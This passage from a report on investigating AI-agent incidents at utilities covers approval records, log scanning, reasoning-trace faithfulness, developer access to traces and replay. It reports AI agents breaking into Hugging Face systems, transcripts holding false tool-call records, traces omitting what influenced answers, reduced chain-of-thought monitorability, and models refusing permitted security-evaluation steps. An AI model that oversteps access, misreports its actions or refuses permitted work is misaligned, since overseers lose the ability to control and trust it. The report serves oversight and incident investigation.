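| Zheng and colleagues, best model for each set | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The differences between methods on long runs mean little because the samples are small. DuoTrace's figure covers 58 long runs. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test set of 28 runs, where one run changes the result by 3.6 percentage points. The drop from short to long runs is more convincing because all three studies found it.

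SOAP did less well overall on TraceElephant, scoring 35.7% on a set of 85 runs and 23.2% on a set of 91, with half of the runs used for testing. These runs averaged about 25 steps and had at most 59, according to figures in *ReCast* (2026).

Some of the remaining errors occur because the analyser's answer does not reflect usable evidence in the trace. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models as the models processed a trace. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the model's written answers found it in 14.3% at best.

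#### What carries over to a utility

None of these runs involved controlling a power grid or a water plant. Most involved searching for facts, fixing code or updating records, and all the tests of natural failures began with a run that had clearly failed. The task should be harder at a utility, which might first have to find the relevant run among thousands. Its agent could also work through a whole shift, taking far more than 59 steps. In an outage, relays, operators and other agents act at the same time, and there may be several causes.

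Other differences favour the utility. An agent with nine permitted tools has fewer ways to go wrong than one with a web browser. Investigators can compare the trace with separate records from the SCADA archive and the grid's recorders, which have no equivalent in the benchmarks. They can also interview staff and spend weeks on one case, whereas the language models in these studies usually had only the trace.

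A utility therefore shouldn't take "50%" as its own chance of finding a cause. The comparisons between full and reduced records are more useful because they depend less on the subject of the task. Leaving out an input removes the same kind of information whether it was a web page or a voltage reading. On that evidence, a utility should keep full inputs for any agent that can affect supply and treat a model's analysis of the trace as leads for people to check.

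### What the approver saw and changed

A trace with every input and output can still leave out the human part of a decision. The OpenTelemetry attribute list has no field for a person's approval or for the limits of an agent's authority. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that logs of system events alone do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share a high-risk task. It also argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible, what someone had delegated, or whether anyone really exercised oversight.

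The paper proposes a minimum set of records for these interactions. The table applies its six elements to the electricity company, with invented examples.

| Element | Example at the utility |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | At 13:30 the shift engineer lets agent-02 open CB-14 without asking |
| Declared and observed role | The company lists the agent as advisory, but operators accept every proposal within seconds |
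| Oversight checkpoints | The agent asks for approval, and a named operator accepts or refuses |
| Repair episodes | The operator points out a wrong node number and the agent starts again |
| Grounding signals | The operator confirms which of two similarly named breakers the agent means |
| Final decision ownership | The record names the person who answers for the command |

The legal argument rests on one reading of Article 12, which mentions approvals only for biometric systems. The evidence for the scheme is also thin. It consists of an invented hiring process and Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. Neither involves an operator with a few seconds to decide. But investigators at a utility will certainly ask who allowed the command, and the elements address that question.

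For a command that needs approval, the log should store exactly what was on the operator's screen. If the screen showed only "Node 7 at 0.94, below limit. Open CB-14?", the operator had no way to notice that the reading was fifteen minutes old. If it also showed the time of measurement, the operator could have noticed, and investigators would turn to training, workload or the screen layout. A record containing only "approved by operator 12" would not distinguish between these cases. The log should also store the original request with the proposal. In the Greek prototype, only comparing the two would reveal that the agent had left out one of the lines.

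The log should also record when the proposal appeared and when the operator decided on it. An approval after one second is strong evidence that the operator did not check the proposal against other data, but an approval after four minutes is much weaker evidence that they did, since they may have spent the time on the phone. Recording how many other alarms and proposals were on the screen would help investigators interpret the delay.

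Operators may change a proposal before they accept it, for instance by lowering a chemical dose from 3 to 2 milligrams per litre. The record then needs the values the agent proposed, the operator approved and the controller received. With only the last, investigators could blame the agent for the operator's edit, or the operator for the agent's choice. Refused and expired proposals are also worth keeping, because nobody can calculate the acceptance rate without them. If an operator has accepted 400 proposals in a row, the approval step may no longer be much of a safeguard.

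When an agent acts alone, the utility should record who granted its standing permission, when, for which equipment, within what limits and until what date. The record of each command should identify the version of the permission in force at the time. The same log should include attempts that the scaffolding blocked, since repeated attempts to exceed the agent's limits give the utility a warning before anything goes wrong.

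### Searching a large volume of logs

An agent that checks voltages every minute would produce more than 500,000 runs a year, far more than people can read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure based on practice at the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR and several other bodies. The analyst defines the purpose, organises the logs in a database, reads some of them, and narrows the question to something detectable. The analyst then builds a scanner, which is any automatic method for finding a pattern, from a keyword search to a language model with written instructions. The last two steps are to check the scanner against human judgement and analyse the results statistically.

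Their worked example uses 1,247 transcripts of four models attempting computer security challenges. The scores were lower than expected, and when the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found that the models had sometimes refused to carry out key steps. A search for phrases such as "dangerous" and "not able" caught a few refusals but missed others, because the models worded their refusals differently. The researchers then wrote instructions for a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, that model sometimes continued the security challenge instead of classifying the transcript, and the researchers had to rewrite the instructions.

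Several of their precautions would help in an incident investigation. The scanner should cite the lines that support its finding, because models sometimes report content that is not there. Human labellers should not see the scanner's answers before giving their own. They should also check a sample of the transcripts it did not flag, to find what it misses. These checks need repeating whenever the model changes.

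When a fault is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs relied on an outdated reading and a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would raise about 100 false alarms and find at most 10 real cases. A person could check a list that short, but reporting the number of flagged runs as the number of faults would be misleading.

Structured fields reduce the need to scan traces with a language model. If every reading in the trace has a time of measurement, a simple database query can list all the commands that followed a reading more than five minutes old. If the time appears only in free text, the utility needs a scanner to find it, and if the time wasn't recorded, the utility cannot answer the question. After the CB-14 outage, such a query would show within minutes whether the agent had acted on old readings before without customers noticing.

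Dubois and colleagues suggest removing incomplete runs when preparing the database, and they did so in their example. This makes sense for comparing models, but it could do harm in an outage, where a run may be incomplete because the agent cut the power to its own server.

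## What reasoning traces can prove

A log of inputs and commands can show that an agent received the 13:52 reading and then asked to open CB-14, but not how the model got from the reading to the request. The reasoning trace appears to show how it did.

A model writes its reasoning trace one token (word fragment) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so the reasoning can influence the answer. Many agents add to the trace after each tool result. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on one problem.

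Training does not guarantee that a reasoning trace is an accurate account. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that prominent published training methods mainly reward a correct final answer and do not check the steps. Training therefore favours text that helps the model reach right answers, whether or not that text describes how the model reached them. Researchers call a trace faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer.

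### What a trace adds to the action log

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives examples from chemistry and materials tasks. One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed without consulting the list. Another mistook a directory for a file, blamed the resulting errors on the heating rate in its simulation, and after three errors had revised none of its six hypotheses. A third noted that its proposed molecule conflicted with a measurement and submitted it anyway. An action log would contain the searches, the failed simulations and the final answers, but not the second agent's wrong diagnosis or the contradiction the third agent ignored.

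The reasoning before the CB-14 command could be just as informative. A misread value ("node 7 is at 0.49") would lead an investigator to the model, a false assumption ("this reading is current") to the data feed, and a rejected alternative ("I could ask the operator, but the voltage is already below the limit") to the agent's permissions.

Investigators have already used reasoning traces to infer agents' motives. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers to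 their tests, although the break-in would have looked much the same with either motive.

### Causes that a trace omits

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, tested how often a trace leaves out something that changed the answer. The researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions, so they knew one likely cause of the answer in advance. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises the results and applies the method to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

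In Young's version, the model first answers a question with no hint, then gets the same question with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, Young counts the hint as an influence and checks whether the trace acknowledges it.

In the Anthropic experiment, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not evidence that the trace is complete.

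The models in Young's study did better, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate averaged 69.7% over 10,276 influenced answers and depended heavily on the type of hint. The last column of the table suggests a rough counterpart at a utility.

| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it | Similar input at a utility |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | An old conclusion in the agent's memory |
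| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% | A senior operator's suggestion |
| Hidden data attached to the question includes an answer key | 69.9% | A label on retrieved data |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | A performance target |
| The answer came from unauthorised access | 79.4% | Data the agent should not have |

The two lowest rates concern inputs that a control-room agent would meet every day.

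The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. On the same traces, a second method that accepted certain key phrases as acknowledgement raised the overall average from 69.7% to 82.6% and the rate for the expert hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The larger rise for the expert hint is presumably because many traces mentioned the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason.

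How much a trace's omission of an influence counts as evidence depends on how often the model acknowledges such influences. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an old note in the agent's memory influenced a command, and the trace does not mention the note. If the model acknowledges such influences 35.5% of the time, and never cites a note that had no effect, the probability falls only to 39%. If it acknowledges them 89.9% of the time, the probability falls to 9%. An investigator would need to know the acknowledgment rate for that model and that kind of input, and would rarely have it.

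Traces may be more reliable in a control room than tests with multiple-choice questions suggest. A model can adopt a hinted answer without working anything out, whereas a long power-flow calculation may require it to write down intermediate steps. But CB-14 needed no long calculation, since the agent only compared one number with a limit.

In a rough keyword count, Young also found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A utility that stored only the agent's final answer would lose most of these acknowledgements.

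### The newest models

Results from early 2026 may not hold for the models a utility would buy today. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what the leading developers had published by mid-October. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It could also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. An investigator can learn less from a model's written reasoning if the model depends on that reasoning less.

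Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models but still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the company's more powerful models. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and that those that publish some use different methods. Investigators therefore have no current figure to compare with the 25% and 39% from 2025.

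Reasoning traces can also be hard to read. In one incident report, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from its agents' reasoning. An investigator who relied on such an interpretation would need the original to check whether anything had been added or removed.

### Reasoning that a trace misstates

A trace can also contain steps that are wrong or that had no part in the decision. This is hard to measure in ordinary language, so Puduppully and colleagues used artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. They trained very small models only on correct worked solutions. On problems like those in training, right answers nearly always came with valid steps. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid steps.

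More than half of these invalid traces had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For example, if two quantities both equaled 21, the model might use one where the problem called for the other. The sum would still be right, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error. A grid agent could make the same mistake by citing the voltage at node 6 when the relevant voltage was at node 7, if both happened to be 0.94.

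In another test, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on worked solutions that belonged to different problems. These models still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, mostly the short ones, without writing a valid solution. The researchers caution that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even if its trace is invalid, and they did not measure faithfulness directly. Models this small may also behave differently from commercial ones. But the drop on unfamiliar problems matters to utilities because outages often involve conditions that a model has rarely or never encountered.

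A reasoning trace can also be misleading about when the model made its decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research in which models settled on an answer early and then kept writing what looked like deliberation. In such a case, the text before the CB-14 command might list three options after the model had in effect chosen one.

### Explanations requested after the event

An investigator could instead ask the agent why it opened the breaker. The answer would be new text, written after the outcome and often without the original context. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that such an answer can be fluent but not name the memory, document or tool result that mattered. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may give different explanations when it gets the same input twice, and may adapt its account to what the questioner seems to want.

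In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning, and the outputs reliably changed. The models seldom disclosed the inserted reasoning in their explanations. Qwen3-235B did so only 17.9% of the time when the inserted hint was extreme. The experiment supports keeping the trace, because it shows that the written reasoning can affect the output. It also counts against asking the model about that reasoning later, since the model may leave it out.

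The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's judgement of a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

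gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 84%, for instance, the gain would be 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 20%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its decisions that an outsider lacks. Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations.

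However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. An agent at a utility might state a sensible rule about when to open breakers, then violate it on the next run.

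These explanations accompanied the answer. An explanation requested weeks after an outage, perhaps from a newer version of the model, would be weaker evidence. If an investigator requests one, the file should label it as a later statement and include the exact question, because a leading question can shape the reply.

### Who holds the original text

A utility may have no reasoning trace to keep. Anthropic's documentation, *Thinking* (as of late November 2026), says that customers never receive the raw reasoning. They can get a summary written by a different model, but newer Claude models omit it unless the customer turns it on. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and supplies summaries only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, describes a similar arrangement.

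All three companies can return an encrypted form of the reasoning, which the customer's software sends back so that the model can continue a task. The utility can store this encrypted reasoning but can't read it, and even the model may become unable to use it. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 can use encrypted reasoning from Fable 5.2, and only in the account that produced it or a linked one. OpenAI's system discards the reasoning if the customer switches to another model family. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also discards reasoning that follows an edited message, so an investigator who replaced the old voltage with a fresh one couldn't carry over the reasoning that came after it.

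A summary is a weaker record than it may appear. If the summary for the CB-14 run did not mention the age of the reading, an investigator could not tell whether the agent's reasoning or the summarising model had left it out. A utility cannot easily get round the restriction by telling the agent to write out its full reasoning in its answer, because Anthropic may refuse such a request on several newer Claude models. Some of these models write short progress notes between tool calls, but the notes are meant to inform the person watching, not to record the model's reasoning.

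Upgrading a model can also change how much of its reasoning is available. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. A utility that upgrades could therefore lose part of its evidence without changing its logging settings.

Davies and Bearman explain that developers set these limits because competitors could train their own models on the raw text, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A utility that needs the original can run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 on its own servers and store everything the model writes. It would have to weigh the benefit of having the full text against how well the model does the job.

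### What a contract would have to secure

For a commercial model, the purchasing contract would need at least four terms:

- The supplier turns on reasoning summaries for every run that can affect equipment, and stores each summary with the encrypted original and the name of the model that produced it.
- The model's developer keeps a readable original, or the ability to decrypt the utility's copy, for as long as the utility keeps the rest of the agent trace. Under an agreement to store no data, the encrypted copy in the utility's log might be the only one left.
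- After an incident, named investigators can read the original by a fixed deadline, with rules on confidentiality.
- The supplier gives notice before a new model or a change of policy alters what the utility can store.

The second and third terms will be the hardest to get. McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that Anthropic offered full reasoning only under an enterprise agreement. Anthropic's November documentation describes no setting that returns the raw text, so a utility would have to ask Anthropic for it.

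Developers have given outsiders access to reasoning traces before. Davies and Bearman note that developers shared raw reasoning with METR for a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may grant access where proportionate to a specific purpose. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read its agents' reasoning, but reserved the right to remove non-public information from their published account. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved. These arrangements all concern specialist evaluators. A small water company would have much less bargaining power, so there is a case for a regulator or industry group negotiating the terms.

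### Whether to require reasoning traces

Supporters of a requirement can argue that a trace may contain the only clue to a false assumption. At CB-14, one sentence in which the agent treated the 13:52 reading as current could save days of work. Storing text also costs little compared with an outage.

Opponents can reply that a wrong explanation may do more harm than none, because a persuasive one could lead investigators to stop looking for other causes. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which concerns models that explain human choices, argues that a trace can suggest a hypothesis if it helps to predict a decision, but that this does not yet make it an explanation. A record-keeping requirement might also affect how developers train their models, since those who expected to be blamed for the content of a trace would have a motive to train for harmless-looking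 text. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising certain content in the reasoning can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

Confidentiality is a weaker objection to keeping reasoning traces when a utility already stores the agent's full context, because that context will contain most of the same sensitive data. The trace can still include new sensitive conclusions, such as which single breaker would cut off a hospital. That is a reason to restrict access to the trace rather than delete it.

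The case for keeping traces is stronger, provided the rules treat them as leads. Most of the harm that opponents fear comes from believing a trace without checking it, which investigators can avoid, but they can't avoid the harm from a missing trace. Utilities should therefore have to keep the original reasoning of agents that can operate equipment, or the summary and encrypted copy if they can't obtain the original. But a trace should never replace the stored context, which lets investigators check the trace.

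### A trace compared with an operator's account

Investigators already work with accounts that may be incomplete or wrong, and they check those accounts against other records, as they did after the 2003 blackout. An operator can leave out an embarrassing detail, misremember the order of events or sincerely give the wrong reason, but investigators still interview operators.

One advantage of a reasoning trace over an interview is that the model wrote it before the action, when the outcome was unknown. In this respect it is closer to a cockpit voice recording. But a human operator remembers the event and can answer follow-up questions. Investigators also have much more experience with errors in people's accounts than with errors in models' traces, and a model's behavior can change with each new version.

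The same discipline can apply to both. The table sets out which findings a trace can support alone.

| Finding | Is the trace enough? | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote down a certain value, assumption or alternative | Yes, if the text is the original and nobody has altered it | None beyond the integrity of the record |
| The agent misread a measurement | No | The stored context and the SCADA archive |
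| The stated reason led to the command | No | Repeated replays with that input changed |
| A message or an old note had no influence | No | Repeated replays without it |
| The agent sent the command and the breaker opened | No | Tool-call, SCADA and sequence-of-events records |
| A person approved the command | No | The approval record |
| The utility should suspend the agent's authority while it investigates | Yes | Further evidence before restoring the authority or assigning blame |

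The last row sets a lower standard because suspending an agent is usually reversible. If a trace contains a plan to exceed the agent's permissions, and the control room can run without the agent, the utility should suspend the agent without waiting for proof that it meant to carry out the plan.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) recommends investigating a suspected misreading by testing the model with controlled questions and varied inputs instead of relying on its explanation. An investigator could give the same model version several sets of voltages with different measurement times and ask which reading is the latest. If it always answers correctly, the fault more likely lies in what the agent did with the reading or in what the scaffolding passed on. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a way to trace each value in an action back through the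 recorded history to its origin. For CB-14, this method would trace the command to the 13:52 reading, whatever reason the model gave.

Tool records also need outside confirmation. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained some false records of tool calls, all on a small scale. If the trace and the agent's own log both show that breaker CB-14 stayed closed, but the substation's recorder shows that it opened, investigators should rely on the recorder for the breaker's position and treat the discrepancy as a second fault to explain.

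## State snapshots and replay

Investigators can test whether the old voltage reading led to the CB-14 command by rerunning the agent with a fresh reading. They need a copy of the agent's state at 14:07 that is complete enough to restore, and a log of messages is usually not enough. For *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to rerun failures from two public collections of agent logs. The logs contained only the agents' messages, so the researchers had to produce new failures and save the agents' state at every step.

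### Four kinds of state

A snapshot has to cover the model, the agent built around it, the agent's tools and the plant. The last column continues the invented example.

| State | What the snapshot holds | CB-14 at 14:07 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings such as the random seed, any adapters | Version 4.1, no adapters |
| Agent | Instructions, context, memory, scaffolding version, permissions | Instructions version 17; may open CB-14 without asking |
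| Tools | Version of each tool, data it returned, pending jobs | Voltage query returned 0.94, measured at 13:52; nothing pending |
| Plant | Measurements and equipment positions, and the values the agent had for them | Node 7 at 0.99 in SCADA, 0.94 in the agent's context |

A product name does not identify the exact model. Ma and colleagues, for example, specify GPT-4o-20241120 rather than just GPT-4o. A supplier can also change an agent's behaviour without changing the base model's version by replacing an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for a task.

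Even when the model is held constant, a replay can differ from the original run. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that a random seed cannot keep a database row from changing or prevent a timeout. The snapshot therefore needs the data each tool returned. It also needs any pending jobs, which are easy to overlook. If the agent had requested a load forecast at 14:05 and the result was due at 14:08, a snapshot without that request would restore an agent that never receives the forecast.

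A snapshot needs to record the plant's state twice, once as SCADA reported it and once as the agent had it, because a difference between the two may have caused the fault. If the agent acted on a wrong voltage, a replay from the SCADA values alone would start from the correct one and would not reproduce the fault.

All four copies also have to describe the same moment. If the utility copied the agent's memory at 14:07:00 and the breaker positions at 14:07:15, the snapshot would combine the agent's memory from before it acted with the breaker's position after it opened.

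### When to take a snapshot

Periodic snapshots, say every hour, suit things that change slowly, such as instructions and permissions. They can also expose changes that nobody logged. If two hourly copies of the instructions differ and there is no change ticket, someone edited them outside the normal process. But a snapshot taken at 14:00 would miss whatever the agent read at 14:06.

Event-triggered snapshots fill that gap. The best trigger is a tool call that can operate equipment, because the scaffolding can save the state before passing on the call. New versions, changed permissions and operator overrides are also useful triggers. An alarm alone is a poor trigger because the state that led to the command may be gone by the time the alarm goes off. Like a grid fault recorder, an agent's recorder can also save what came before the trigger by keeping the last few minutes in a buffer.

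When little changes between snapshots, a utility can save storage by keeping one full base copy a day and recording every change after it. To restore the state at 14:07, its software loads the base copy and applies the changes in order. If one change is lost, every later state rebuilt from that copy will be wrong, perhaps without any visible sign.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests agents in a simulated online shop. It restores any step by repeating the agent's recorded actions from the starting state, and it checks that every result matches the original byte for byte before changing anything. A utility could run the same check on its agent's memory and tools, but it could check the plant's restored values only against the SCADA archive.

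### Three uses of replay

The simplest kind of replay doesn't run the model. It sends the model's recorded responses to the scaffolding again, which handles them as it did before. This tests the ordinary software, for instance whether the scaffolding removed the time of measurement or whether the approval screen displayed it. It can't show how the model would respond to different data, because the responses are fixed.

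Rerunning the model on the same inputs measures how often it produces the same command. This is the baseline for any further test.

Investigators can then change one input and compare the results with the baseline. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a system that feeds an agent its recorded results up to a chosen step, makes the change there and lets the run continue live. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) lists the changes an investigator might make: have the model decide again, force a different action, replace a tool result, edit the earlier context, or swap the model.

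Changing only one thing takes care, because replacing "0.94, measured at 13:52" with "0.99, measured at 14:07" alters both the value and its age. To separate the two effects, investigators would also run 0.94 with the new time and 0.99 with the old one. If the agent opens the breaker whenever the value is 0.94, whatever its age, the time of measurement probably doesn't affect the model's decision.

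Replays must have no connection to the real plant, or a rerun could open CB-14 again. For this reason, Shah's method replaces tools that have real side effects with mock versions.

### Why a rerun can differ

A language model scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. On most servers, identical inputs don't give identical outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score.

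*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In an extreme case, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking. The model then writes a different word, which for an agent may be part of a tool call, and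 everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found a second source of variation that occurs even without batching. An agent resends its whole history at every step, so servers save time by caching their calculations for text they have already processed. The study ran 80 multi-step tool-use tasks at temperature zero, one request at a time. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token. For one small Qwen model, runs with caching on diverged from runs with it off in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. Cached runs also repeated exactly when the researchers restored the cache to its earlier condition. The cache's contents are therefore part of the model's state, although the request does not include them.

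*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Decisions are therefore hardest to reproduce when the agent gave nearly equal probability to two actions, such as opening a breaker and asking the operator. These cases are likely to matter in an investigation.

Software that always adds in the same order removes the batch effect. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but in a separate speed test the work took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a later version reduced the overhead from about 61.5% to 34%. Shared servers slow down more. In a test by *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed deterministic output cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each batch instead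 and processed 15% to 324% more than the fixed-order method.

A deterministic mode helps to reproduce a run only if it was on during the original, so its drawbacks affect daily operation. A utility that hosts an open-weight model for one control-room agent could probably accept them. Customers of a provider's hosted model usually cannot turn on such a mode, and Shah notes that some current models do not even accept a temperature setting.

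### What fifty reruns can establish

A single rerun may differ by chance, so investigators have to repeat it and count the outcomes. Suppose they rerun the CB-14 decision 50 times with the original context and 50 times with a current reading.

| Reading in the context | Runs that opened CB-14 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94, measured at 13:52 | 34 of 50 | 68% | 54% to 79% |
| 0.99, measured at 14:07 | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1% to 13% |

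The intervals use Wilson's method, which Shah also uses, and they are far apart. The old reading clearly makes the command more likely. Investigators can also estimate how often the current reading would have prevented it. The agent opens the breaker in 4% of runs even with the current reading, so at most 4 of the 68 percentage points can be runs in which it would have done so anyway:

share of commands that a current reading would have prevented ≥ (0.68 − 0.04) ÷ 0.68 = 94%

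With the least favourable end of each interval, the figure falls to about 75%.

That is strong evidence about the reruns, but the outage was one run. The calculation applies to the outage only if the replay reproduced everything that mattered, and investigators may not know what they left out. In 16 of the 50 reruns, the agent had the old reading and left the breaker closed, so something else, perhaps chance or the state of the server's cache, also affected the outcome. The two commands sent with a correct reading show that the agent could make the same mistake without the old reading. A report could fairly conclude that the old reading probably led to the command, and give the numbers.

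A low baseline would be harder to interpret. If only one of the 50 unchanged reruns had opened the breaker, either the original run was a rare event or the snapshot lacked something important.

On a deterministic server, 50 reruns with the same seed, inputs and cache would all give the same answer and so count as one observation. Investigators would instead have to vary the seed, if the original setting allowed randomness, or make small changes that should not affect the answer, such as swapping the order of two unrelated readings.

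Unchanged reruns are as important as changed ones. In *Repair or Resample?*, Canale and Soulis found that rerunning without guidance fixed 6.9% of failures, so they subtract the success rate of unchanged reruns from that of changed ones. They also exclude failures that an unchanged rerun often fixes.

Replay results can still mislead when two causes work together. Suppose the agent opens CB-14 only if the reading is old and the agent's instructions allow it to act without asking. Correcting either cause prevents the command, so each looks fully responsible, and their measured effects add up to roughly 200%. Shah addresses this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every combination of the other factors. In a simulation with two equal causes, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and it assigned about zero to a third, irrelevant step. A utility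 may find it more useful to know that correcting either cause would prevent a repeat.

Rerunning from an early step makes the model redo every later decision too, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah's rule is to look for the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome.

### Testing an explanation: DoVer

DoVer applies this kind of test to explanations that a language model proposes after reading a log. Ma and colleagues first reviewed 29 failures from the Who&When benchmark and judged the label for the decisive step uncertain in 14. Some of these 14 had more than one problem. In nine, the agents had made several attempts with different strategies, each with its own mistake. In seven, there was no clear error at the labelled step, and in five, the fault lay between two agents. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the certain labels and 7% of the uncertain ones, so some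 of the low scores on the benchmark may reflect doubtful labels.

The method therefore uses no labels. It splits a failed run into separate attempts. For each attempt, a language model suggests which step went wrong and writes a correction, either to the plan or to an instruction from the coordinating agent. The software restores the state from just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times. The explanation counts as confirmed if at least two reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the correction and still made little progress.

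| Tasks | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks (AssistantBench) | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| General assistant tasks (GAIA) from Who&When | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easiest GAIA tasks | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| School mathematics (GSMPlus) | 49.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The remaining explanations were partly confirmed. Many tests were inconclusive because the agents did not or could not carry out the correction. In one case, the correction was for a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. One refuted explanation was that an agent had failed to find a file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing. An investigator who only read the log might have accepted that explanation.

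The success rates are probably higher than they would be in real incidents, because the model that wrote the corrections had the right answer to the task. The main results also lack a control group of unchanged reruns. Three reruns are too few to separate even three successes out of three from none out of three, since the confidence intervals, 44% to 100% and 0% to 56%, overlap. A utility investigating one serious outage could run many more.

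### A recorder built for replay: NovaFabric

NovaFabric is an open-source recorder that stores an agent run as a folder of files, called a capsule. It can capture model and tool calls without changes to the agent's code. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, October 2026), a technical report by its developer, describes the current release and labels each function by maturity.

| Function | Status |
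|---|---|
| Read through a stored run without executing anything | Works |
| Run the agent's software again with stored model responses and some stored tool results | Works |
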